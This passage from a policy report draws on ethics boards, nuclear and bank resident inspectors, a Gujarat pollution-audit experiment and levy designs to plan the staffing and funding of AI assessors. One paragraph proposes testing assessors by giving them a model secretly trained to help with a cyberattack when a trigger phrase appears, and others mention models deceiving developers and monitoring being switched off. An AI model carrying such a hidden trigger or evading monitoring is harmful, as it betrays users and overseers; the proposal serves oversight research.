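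StrokeNet's board also ran short of staff because, as part of a public university, it struggled to hire quickly when work increased. In 2019 it stopped using a dedicated StrokeNet team and trained all the university's ethics coordinators to handle the network's studies, a small-scale form of pooling. A year later the network added an outside board, which now oversees four of its main trials. Linke and colleagues consider the central board a success, though several of them work at the university that runs it.

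### What a local board knows

People who work on local boards often defend them on the grounds that they know the hospital, a view that *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* explores. A local board may know things that a protocol does not contain, such as that a surgeon already supervises too many trials, that many of a clinic's patients do not read English well, or that a researcher has ignored instructions before. Researchers can also stop a board member in the corridor and ask for advice before they make a mistake.

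In the usual compromise, the central board decides whether the study is ethical, and each hospital supplies facts about its own staff, patients and local rules. At StrokeNet, the lead hospital describes the trial once and every other hospital completes a form about itself. The board added tick boxes to some forms because free-text answers had led to many follow-up questions.

Hospitals also keep some duties. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* says the rules do not clearly assign responsibility for checking researchers' qualifications, managing conflicts of interest and protecting data, so the reliance agreement has to assign it. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022) draw on more than 70 studies in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*. They recommend separating the board's role from the hospital's and collecting local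 facts in a standard format.

Even a well-designed form creates work. NCI's help desk received 6,819 requests in 2016, and half of them concerned the review of local facts.

A more serious weakness is that the central board relies on the hospital to describe itself. The overworked surgeon may not mention the other trials, and the form may not include a question about them. Visits could reveal this, but GAO found that central boards seldom make routine visits. Of the five university, hospital and similar boards it questioned, four routinely visited research sites at their own institutions or had colleagues do so, but none of the four did this when acting as the single board for another institution. Officials at two of them said they expected the other institution's compliance staff to monitor the research and report problems.

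The sample was small, but it shows how knowledge can be lost when a central board takes over review. The hospital's board no longer reviews the study, and the central board has nobody on site. The compromise works only if somebody at the hospital still has the time and the duty to check on the study, and can report to the central board without asking the hospital's management first.

### Two companies with most of the commercial market

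Commercial boards have benefited from the move to central review. GAO calls a board independent if it does not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Most large independent boards are businesses that charge for each review. Independent boards reviewed 25% of American research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of all boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise, because it stopped much of the research at universities and hospitals.

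In 2021, two companies owned by private equity investors, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. Both grew by buying competitors, and the market is now more concentrated than auditing, where four firms dominate.

Many customers chose independent boards for their speed. Four independent boards told GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing a protocol, while three boards at universities and similar institutions took three to eight weeks. Independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week, whereas other boards mostly depend on volunteers who also treat patients or teach students.

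The single-board rules probably also contributed to this concentration, since commercial boards had more experience serving many sites at once. Governments could cause the same kind of concentration by requiring AI developers to use a shared assessor.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a focus on profit or speed might have made boards with private equity investors less attentive to possible harm to participants. Three of the 11 experts thought a for-profit board might be more inclined to approve a study to satisfy a client. Some commercial boards try to prevent this by keeping sales staff out of meetings and forbidding board members to own shares in the company. But universities also earn money from the trials their boards approve. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, a quarter of academic board members who had a conflict of interest in a study had voted on it.

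In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested commercial ethics boards by inventing a medical device and sending a protocol for it to three of them. One board approved the protocol and later closed. GAO also registered a fictitious board with the government, which accepted it because officials did not check whether the information in registrations was true. California's register of AI auditors will need to verify the information that auditors submit.

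Government inspections are too rare to make up for weak ethics boards. About 2,300 boards reviewed federally regulated research in 2021. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and at that rate it would need about 17 years to inspect every board once. The HHS office that shares this work aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

Neither agency has measured how well boards protect patients, partly because there is no agreed way to do it. The evidence in favour of central boards therefore concerns time and money, and cannot show whether they make patients more or less safe. If a central board overlooks a danger in a protocol, it exposes patients at every hospital in the trial, rather than only at the one hospital a local board covers.

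Supervisors of AI assessors could avoid some of this uncertainty by repeating GAO's test. They could train a model to have a hidden fault, such as helping with a cyberattack when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and give it to several assessors without telling them about the fault. This would show which assessors found it, and whether two separate teams found more than a single team twice the size.

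### What carries over to AI

Central ethics review works largely because a hospital can email its protocol to a distant board, whose members can judge most of the important questions by reading it. An AI developer's evidence is much harder to share, because much of it is secret or known only to employees. A central AI assessor would need to send people to the developer to collect the kind of facts that a hospital enters on a form.

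Centralising AI evaluation would also bring different savings. The 43 clinics were all taking part in the same study, so one review could have replaced most of the 43 separate ones. Five AI developers build five different models, and a central body would still have to examine each one. It would need fewer staff than separate teams, about a fifth fewer in the earlier pooling example, because less staff time would go unused.

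Authorities do repeat each other's work when several of them examine the same AI model. The British institute, its American counterpart, the European AI Office and an assessor licensed under a future federal law could all examine a new OpenAI model, and each would have to learn how it behaves. This is the closest parallel to a medical trial at many hospitals. One authority could lead the review while the others covered local matters such as their own languages and laws.

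Suppose *n* authorities each need *c* weeks of work on questions they all share and *l* weeks on local ones. Separate reviews take *n*(*c* + *l*) weeks. If one authority does the shared work, and relying on it costs each authority *r* weeks of coordination, the total is *c* + *n*(*l* + *r*). The shared review takes less work whenever

*r* < *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

If the shared part took 28 person-weeks, as METR's November report did, five authorities would save work as long as coordination took each of them less than about 22 person-weeks. For two authorities the limit would be 14, so even an inefficient agreement would probably save staff time.

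Having a lead authority might not save time, however. StrokeNet's hospitals needed more than 100 days to renew an agreement that most had already accepted in an earlier form, while AI evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Authorities would have to sign a master agreement like SMART IRB before the model arrived, and keep the list of contacts up to date. They would also have to decide who pays the lead authority. Otherwise the lead authority, like NCI, would pay for a review that saves money mainly for others.

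## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

A central assessor of AI developers would have to send people to the developers' sites, whereas an ethics board can do most of its work from a distance. American nuclear and bank regulators have for decades employed specialists centrally and posted some of them at the companies they supervise. Anthropic has likened METR's six people to resident bank examiners.

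The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It had 20 resident inspectors in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania sped up the resident inspector programme, and by 1981 every operating site had residents. Congress worried in 1980 that one inspector might not know enough to oversee everything in a plant, and that frequent contact with the plant's staff might make an inspector less objective (NRC 1999).

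### What residents do

Resident inspectors need to know the plant's condition before they can choose what to inspect. NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) sets out their routine for learning it. They walk through the control room, look for alarms and unexpected readings, and discuss them with the operators. Several times a week they read the plant's logs. They sit in on planning and shift-handover meetings, and they tour the plant looking for leaks, corrosion, fire hazards, unauthorised modifications and exhausted workers. They may also follow an operator on rounds to learn about faults that nobody has written down.

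If a single issue takes more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection under the relevant procedure. This rule separates keeping up with the plant from investigating it. Krell complained that keeping up with Anthropic would leave METR's team of six there little time to investigate.

Formal inspections cover only small samples of what the operator does, chosen mainly for their importance to safety. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends or holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern. An AI assessor who worked only office hours could easily fail to notice that an engineer had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend.

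The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The NRC can add more if, for example, the reactors at a site have different designs. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without a resident or a substitute.

The programme originally placed one inspector at each site. An early NRC report called having a colleague the best protection against loss of objectivity. A second resident can notice when the first has stopped asking awkward questions, and also keeps the office open during holidays and training.

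### Generalists on site, specialists in the region

The NRC dealt with the gap in expertise by posting generalists at the plants and keeping most specialists elsewhere. Inspectors from its regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering design, radiation controls, security and fire protection. Before each visit, they ask the senior resident about the state of the plant and which employees are available, so they need less time to get oriented.

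Residents and regional inspectors can also ask experts at headquarters for help. They need no permission for a quick question. Help that takes more than a few hours needs approval from the expert's manager, and help that takes more than 16 hours needs approval from senior managers in both offices.

This works only if residents recognise when they need a specialist. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors were based at the plant while the hole grew, and some knew about the acid deposits. GAO later found that they had not appreciated how serious the deposits were.

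Help for residents can also come too late. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, only 52% of residents in a 2014 survey by the NRC's Inspector General said they received timely, high-quality technical support. Under the NRC's manual, regional managers are now expected to give residents regular opportunities to say what support they need.

Copying this arrangement could reduce the number of AI assessors needed. In the earlier example, ten developers needed 60 assessors in separate teams and about 46 in a single pool. Sharing only part of the work saved almost no staff because each small team kept its own reserve. Residents do not need a reserve if outside specialists can take on any work the residents cannot handle.

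If each of the ten developers had two residents and an average of four people's work, and a shared pool did what the residents couldn't, the system would need about 47 people, 20 of them residents and 27 in the pool. The residents would almost always be busy. Only the pool would lose time to relearning, and the system would need fewer people than ten separate teams unless that loss reached just under a third of the pool's hours. But developers would have to admit specialists who also visit their rivals, which Anthropic's separation of the METR team currently prevents.

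In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry, urged the NRC in *Accelerating NRC Reform* to eliminate its regions to make oversight more consistent and efficient. The complaint about consistency has some basis, since the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that public inspection reports from the four regions varied in how much detail they gave to support their findings. It blamed an unclear standard and minimal training, both of which the NRC can fix without closing the regional offices.

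### How the operator pays

Operators pay for most of this through fees. The NRC's fees for the 2026 financial year are meant to recover nearly all of its costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Blesses New Nuclear Pump-Testing Rulebook* (2026). When a resident inspector helps with an inspection at another plant, the NRC bills that plant. It also bills operators directly for support from headquarters once that support exceeds 16 hours.

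The NRC charged operators a little over $300 an hour in 2025. Two residents who each billed 1,500 hours would cost an operator more than $900,000 a year. The operator cannot choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector, and the inspector's salary does not depend on the findings. A plant whose performance declines gets extra inspections and a larger bill. This rewards safe operation but also gives the operator a reason to dispute findings.

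### From five years to ten

The NRC originally planned to move residents at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) agreed that moving made inspectors more objective by giving them more varied experience, but warned that it might lead experienced inspectors to leave. A move would have cost a resident an average of $7,700 (about $25,000 in today's money) more than the government's allowance. According to GAO, the NRC had not yet forced anyone to move because it feared many would resign.

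The limit rose to seven years in 1997 and to ten in September 2025. Christopher Hanson, then an NRC commissioner, supported the second extension because compulsory moves made the posts hard to fill (Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The Commission's decision also opened the job to more applicants with a background in physical science (Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*).

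Rotation has a cost even if nobody resigns. Suppose a new resident works at half speed for the first year. The roughly 55 American sites need about 110 residents, which gives these figures if everyone stays until the limit:

| Longest posting | Working time lost to learning the site | New residents needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 22 |
| 7 years | 7% | 16 |
| 10 years | 5% | 11 |

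Raising the limit from five years to ten saves the equivalent of five or six inspectors and halves the number of posts to fill. The real saving would be smaller because some residents leave early. In 2002, when the limit was seven years, the median senior resident had been at their current site for three years, according to the NRC. That would fit a typical posting of about six years.

The NRC can also reduce the loss of knowledge by overlapping postings. It may assign a new resident to a reactor site up to 12 months before the current one leaves. If two residents start five years apart and each stays for ten, one of them always has at least five years' experience of the site.

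It is less clear how much the extra three years might reduce inspectors' objectivity. Neither Hanson nor Safford cites any measurement of how inspectors' judgement changes after the seventh year. NRC staff concluded that other safeguards would detect a loss of objectivity. The Commission asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but that would not show whether inspectors had become more lenient.

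Some of the other safeguards impose little burden. Residents usually live near the plant, but NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve its employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. This is much stricter than METR's position, which is to disclose its staff's strong social ties to AI companies. At certain nuclear fuel plants, residents must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, under NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). That takes about 2% of their working time and does not require anyone to move.

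Clear rules also matter. In 2024 the NRC introduced exceptions to the seven-year limit but left the limit strict in another part of its manual. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that such inconsistency could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC then removed the stricter version.

### Fewer visits from outside

The NRC also began to rely more on residents while it was lengthening their postings. The NRC (2026) expects changes it approved in March to cut the hours of its basic inspection programme by 38%. Each plant keeps at least two residents, who will take over some work from the regional teams. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), those teams will be smaller and visit less often, and inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

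The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time but found very little. That is a good reason to move inspectors to riskier work. But the NRC is also changing its criteria so that it records fewer minor findings, so a fall in findings after 2026 will not by itself show that plants have improved.

Together, these changes mean residents will do more of the inspecting, may stay three years longer, and will see fewer colleagues from outside who could question their judgement.

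The NRC already tracks whether residents get experience elsewhere. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that this measure was rated red, the worst rating, and attributes this to the government shutdown late in the year. Seven resident offices also fell below 90% of intended staffing in 2025, although staffing was better than in previous years.

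### Examiners at large banks

Large American banks have much bigger resident teams. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 40 more. Resident examiners read a bank's internal risk reports, question its managers and test its controls. One examiner usually leads each team.

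Even a team of that size can miss a large risk. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion that year on trades by its chief investment office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of some of its regular reports and that the OCC had overlooked warning signs.

The OCC gets its money from compulsory fees on banks, based mostly on their assets, rather than from Congress. A bank cannot refuse to pay after a harsh examination, but it can sometimes change regulator by changing its legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A central assessor of AI developers would be under less pressure to be lenient if developers could not switch to another regulator.

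The OCC reorganised its supervision in October 2025 into separate groups for large, regional and community banks (OCC, 2025). The large-bank group covers banks with more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent, according to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*. Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025) reports that the higher thresholds could ease oversight of some of the biggest regional lenders.

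Examiners' discretion is changing too. For community banks, OCC (2025) removed the examination requirements set only by its own policy but kept a full on-site examination in each cycle. A joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, covers when examiners may issue formal criticisms, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC says this focuses attention on the most significant risks. It could also leave examiners less able to make a bank fix the smaller problems they find.

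### Evidence on capture

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. It gave him access to its staff on condition that the results stayed secret. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim interviewed dozens of employees and found in 2009 that the New York Fed had become too deferential to banks. He also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down findings to reach a consensus.

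Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up, and encouraging them to do so. Rotation alone would not have solved the problem he described, because a newly arrived examiner would still have reported to the same bosses. He interviewed people at one institution and had no comparison group, so his evidence cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside banks.

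The same concern arose again after the New York Fed in 2012 fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. The New York Fed denied that her finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides statistical evidence from smaller banks, which federal and state supervisors examined in turn on a timetable fixed in advance. Because both rated the same banks, differences in their ratings could not simply reflect differences between banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. Bank failure rates were higher in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

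The study compares agencies, so it does not show what happens when one examiner replaces another from the same agency. It found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. The supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. A regional assessor in a state that depends on AI companies could feel similar pressure to protect the local economy, even without an improper relationship with a company.

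Supervising from a distance also has drawbacks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after the OCC closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. Local supervisors had apparently been restraining these banks, even if closeness also made some supervisors more lenient.

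Together the two studies support keeping assessors close to the company while a more distant authority regularly repeats some of their work. They give no basis for choosing between five, seven and ten years.

### Legal powers that AI assessors lack

Six people is a large team by nuclear standards and a tiny one by banking standards:

| Supervised company or site | Assessors on site | Legal right to be there |
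|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site with one or two reactors | 2 from the NRC | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | About 65 from the OCC and 40 from the New York Fed | Yes |
| Anthropic | 6 from METR | No |
| OpenAI | 6 from Apollo, plus teams from three other bodies | No |

Setting the number of resident inspectors by headcount gives very different answers depending on whether the ratio comes from nuclear plants or banks. A nuclear plant with 700 workers has one resident for every 350, while JPMorgan, with about 260,000 employees, had one examiner for roughly every 2,500. An AI developer with 5,000 employees would have 14 residents at the first ratio and two at the second. It is better to base the number on how many risky activities need watching and how quickly they change. A developer that trains a new model every few months changes much faster than a power station.

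Federal rules require a nuclear operator to give resident inspectors rent-free office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. Anthropic gives METR access similar to an employee's, but by agreement rather than under a legal requirement. OpenAI gives its assessors less access.

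Legal powers also help assessors hear from employees. Federal law protects nuclear workers who take safety concerns to the NRC, so unlike Apollo's staff at OpenAI, a resident does not depend on a list of approved interviewees. The regulators can also order changes or impose penalties based on what residents find, whereas METR and Apollo can only report and publish what their agreements allow.

Rotating inspectors would be harder to copy. The NRC can move a resident from one company's plant to another's, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets can face prosecution. An AI developer would be much more reluctant to admit someone who had just spent two years inside its closest rival. There are only a handful of large developers, so an assessment body would soon run out of places to send its staff.

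An AI evaluation body could bring its resident evaluators back to headquarters after a posting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now normally lets resident inspectors telework full-time for up to three years at the end of a posting, so that they do not have to relocate immediately. AI evaluators could still do useful work during a six-month cooling-off period away from company secrets by testing released models, building tests or training their successors.

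## Who pays the assessor: a field experiment and proposals for a shared fund

A nuclear operator pays for its resident inspectors but cannot choose them. AI developers usually choose the assessors they pay, as do manufacturers that hire European notified bodies. To test whether this arrangement distorts results, four economists changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

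### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the air and waste water.

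Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

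The experiment ran for two years from 2009, in partnership with the state's pollution regulator, and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them, the control group, under the old system. They changed several things at once for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
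- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

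Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise checks at control plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

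The plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduces it to 0.14.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to have consequences. An honest report on an AI developer may achieve less if no authority has to act on it.

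### What the experiment could not separate

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so nobody can tell from their results what paying auditors from a central pool would do by itself. It might do very little. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, whoever paid them. If auditors got higher fees but no repeat checks, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

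Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the new system did not improve reporting simply by attracting more honest firms. Extra profit probably explains little of the improvement either, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by 21,000. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped. When it began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. But the bonus began at all of these plants at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

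The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300. They measured only two years, and warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The whole system would be hard to copy for AI assessment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, so a plant could not predict which one it would get. A draw among four or five AI assessors, some of them unable to test for a particular risk, would be much easier to predict. A bonus for accuracy also needs a reliable answer to compare with, which a second technician can provide by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument. AI assessors have no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer.

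Assignments would also have to last longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a complicated client's books. The same reasoning applies to an assessor who has to learn a developer's systems.

### Five sources of money

Philanthropists and developers now provide most of the money for private AI assessors. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is so little evidence about how well they work. The main options differ as follows:

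| Source | Who bears the cost in the end | Who chooses the assessor | What happens when money tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer's customers and shareholders | Usually the developer | The developer buys a narrower or cheaper assessment |
| Levy | Customers and shareholders of all the developers | The fund or a regulator | The fund shrinks, or each developer pays more |
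| Taxes | Taxpayers | The government | Politicians freeze or cut the budget |
| Philanthropy | Donors, and taxpayers if gifts earn tax relief | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers whom to admit | Donors may switch to other causes |
| Insurers or customers | Developers through premiums, or buyers of AI products | The insurer or customer | Insurers exclude AI risks, and customers skip the assessment |

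A fee from the developer, such as Anthropic's payment to Accenture, is quick to arrange and costs the public nothing directly. The best-known failure of this arrangement is in credit ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes how banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

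A company can pay for an assessment without choosing the assessor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank or other financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. An assessor has much less reason to please a client that cannot withhold the fee or hire a replacement.

Levies are common in other industries. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the FDA's reviews of new medicines, and nuclear operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs. From 1 January 2027, New York will require AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to pay a share of the running costs of a new state oversight office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will monitor compliance and collect incident reports.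 The charge covers the office's own costs and does not create a fund for outside evaluators, though New York could collect money for one in the same way.

Tax money makes an assessor independent of developers but usually comes with limits on pay. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most American government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. An assessor funded by a levy and outside the civil service could pay more.

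Assessors funded by philanthropy can avoid both the pay caps and the developers' money, and METR's $71 million in commitments shows how much one well-known body can raise. But donors can't make a developer give assessors access, and they have no duty to fund the lesser-known assessors that a larger system would need.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. An insurer might therefore want a stricter assessor than the developer would choose. But one AI disaster could produce claims all over the world at once, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Developers also have little reason to buy cover for harm they would never have to pay for, so this source of funding depends on strong liability laws.

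A hospital or bank could instead pay for an assessment before adopting a model. But hundreds of hospitals may use the same model, and each would prefer that another hospital pay. Governments could partly solve this by requiring an audit of any AI system they buy.

### A fund that chooses and pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

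An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competition law restricts what rival developers may organise together. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, move them to a different developer after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

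If five companies paid an average of $30 million, the fund would have $150 million a year. At UK AISI's level of spending per employee, that could support about 170 people. In such a small field, the fund would probably run out of qualified people to hire before it ran out of money, so it would need to spend some of its income on training.

A weakness of the proposed formula is that a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, even if it trains very powerful models. Total spending on AI development would be a fairer basis.

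The larger problem is that Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be voluntary. An AI company could join for the good publicity and leave after the first damaging report, unless a law or a long contract prevented it. Meta set up a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

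At least one of the developers that would have to pay supports the idea. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) backed government or pooled industry funding for evaluators. It also suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. Random assignment was an important part of the Gujarat experiment. But in October, Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that a draft federal bill from Anthropic might let developers pay the evaluators themselves. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its framework.

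Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that governments should pay into a shared fund alongside companies. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and separate committees judge its research independently of both funders.

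### Boiler owners who hired their own inspectors

Koivula and Tlaie draw on the example of German factory owners who shared the cost of safety inspections in the 1860s. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. An inspector might have found the crack that caused the explosion, but the state of Baden, unlike Prussia, had no inspections.

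A year later, 22 Baden businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. They followed an English example. TÜV Nord, which descends from one of the German associations, traces that example to steam users in Manchester.

Few other owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler operators to do so, according to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history. With more members, the association could afford its first full-time engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found badly designed boilers, jammed safety valves and staff who did not know how to run their equipment. A year later he reported that no boiler he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

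Other regions soon copied Mannheim. Boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg founded their own association in 1869, and 80 operators in the Rhineland formed another in 1877, according to TÜV Rheinland. Germany had about 20 associations within ten years. From 1871, members no longer had to admit a state inspector, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*. This gave owners another reason to pay.

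These were regional bodies, each close to its members' factories and paid by those members. They were slow to agree on what counted as safe. There were no binding rules for testing materials until 1881, and before then the engineers relied largely on their own judgement.

The boiler owners' history supports pooling, but it supports a voluntary AI fund less well. Membership grew quickly only after the government stepped in. The owners also had a strong reason to want strict inspectors, since an explosion could destroy their own factory and kill their own workers. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no connection to its developer.

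The Mannheim association also came under commercial pressure, despite its origins. Its successor, TÜV Süd, now gets its income from clients' fees. In 2018 it certified the stability of a Brazilian mining dam that collapsed a few months later, killing about 270 people.

### Splitting $100 million among 14 developers

A compulsory levy would keep developers from leaving the fund, but the authority would have to decide how much each one pays. Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year from one giant developer, three large ones and ten small ones. The revenues here are invented, and add up to $100 billion:

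| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue, small firms exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 giant | $60 billion | $7.1 million | $60 million | $62.5 million |
| 3 large | $12 billion each | $7.1 million each | $12 million each | $12.5 million each |
| 10 small | $400 million each | $7.1 million each | $0.4 million each | Nothing |

With equal shares, the ten small firms would pay 71% of the levy although they earn only 4% of the revenue. Each would pay 1.8% of its revenue, compared with about 0.01% for the largest firm. A small firm's share, $7.1 million, would pay about 14 researchers for a year at the highest salary METR has advertised.

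If the levy were proportional to revenue, every developer would pay 0.1% of its revenue. A company that passed the whole cost on to customers would add two cents to a $20 monthly subscription.

Exempting the small firms, which fall below New York's $500 million revenue threshold, would add only $2.5 million to the largest firm's bill. A firm that had just crossed the threshold would owe about $520,000, too little to discourage it from growing. If the levy were instead split equally among the firms above the threshold, that firm would owe $20 million, or 4% of its revenue.

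A levy based on revenue makes the fund depend heavily on the giant. If the giant's revenue halved and the rate stayed at 0.1%, the fund would lose $30 million. To keep its budget, it would have to raise the rate to 0.14%, and a small firm with unchanged revenue would pay 43% more. A reserve equal to several months' spending would give the fund time to adjust.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could spend $2 billion training a powerful model and owe nothing because it had no sales. Basing half the levy on development spending would make such a laboratory pay. Small developers might still pay less than it costs to assess them, because even a small audit needs specialists in several fields. The largest developer would then subsidise its smaller rivals, but the alternatives are to leave them unassessed or charge them fees that some could not afford.

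### Fear of a monopoly

Some critics worry that official gatekeepers would restrict competition. In the partisan newsletter piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban on new bridges. The piece is about licensing under the FRONTIER Act, but a fund that always hired the same few assessors could cause similar delays.

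The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised an earlier version of New York's law for giving state officials too much authority at the expense of legislators. A levy could further weaken legislators' control over those officials, because an office that charges the companies it oversees depends less on the legislature for its budget.

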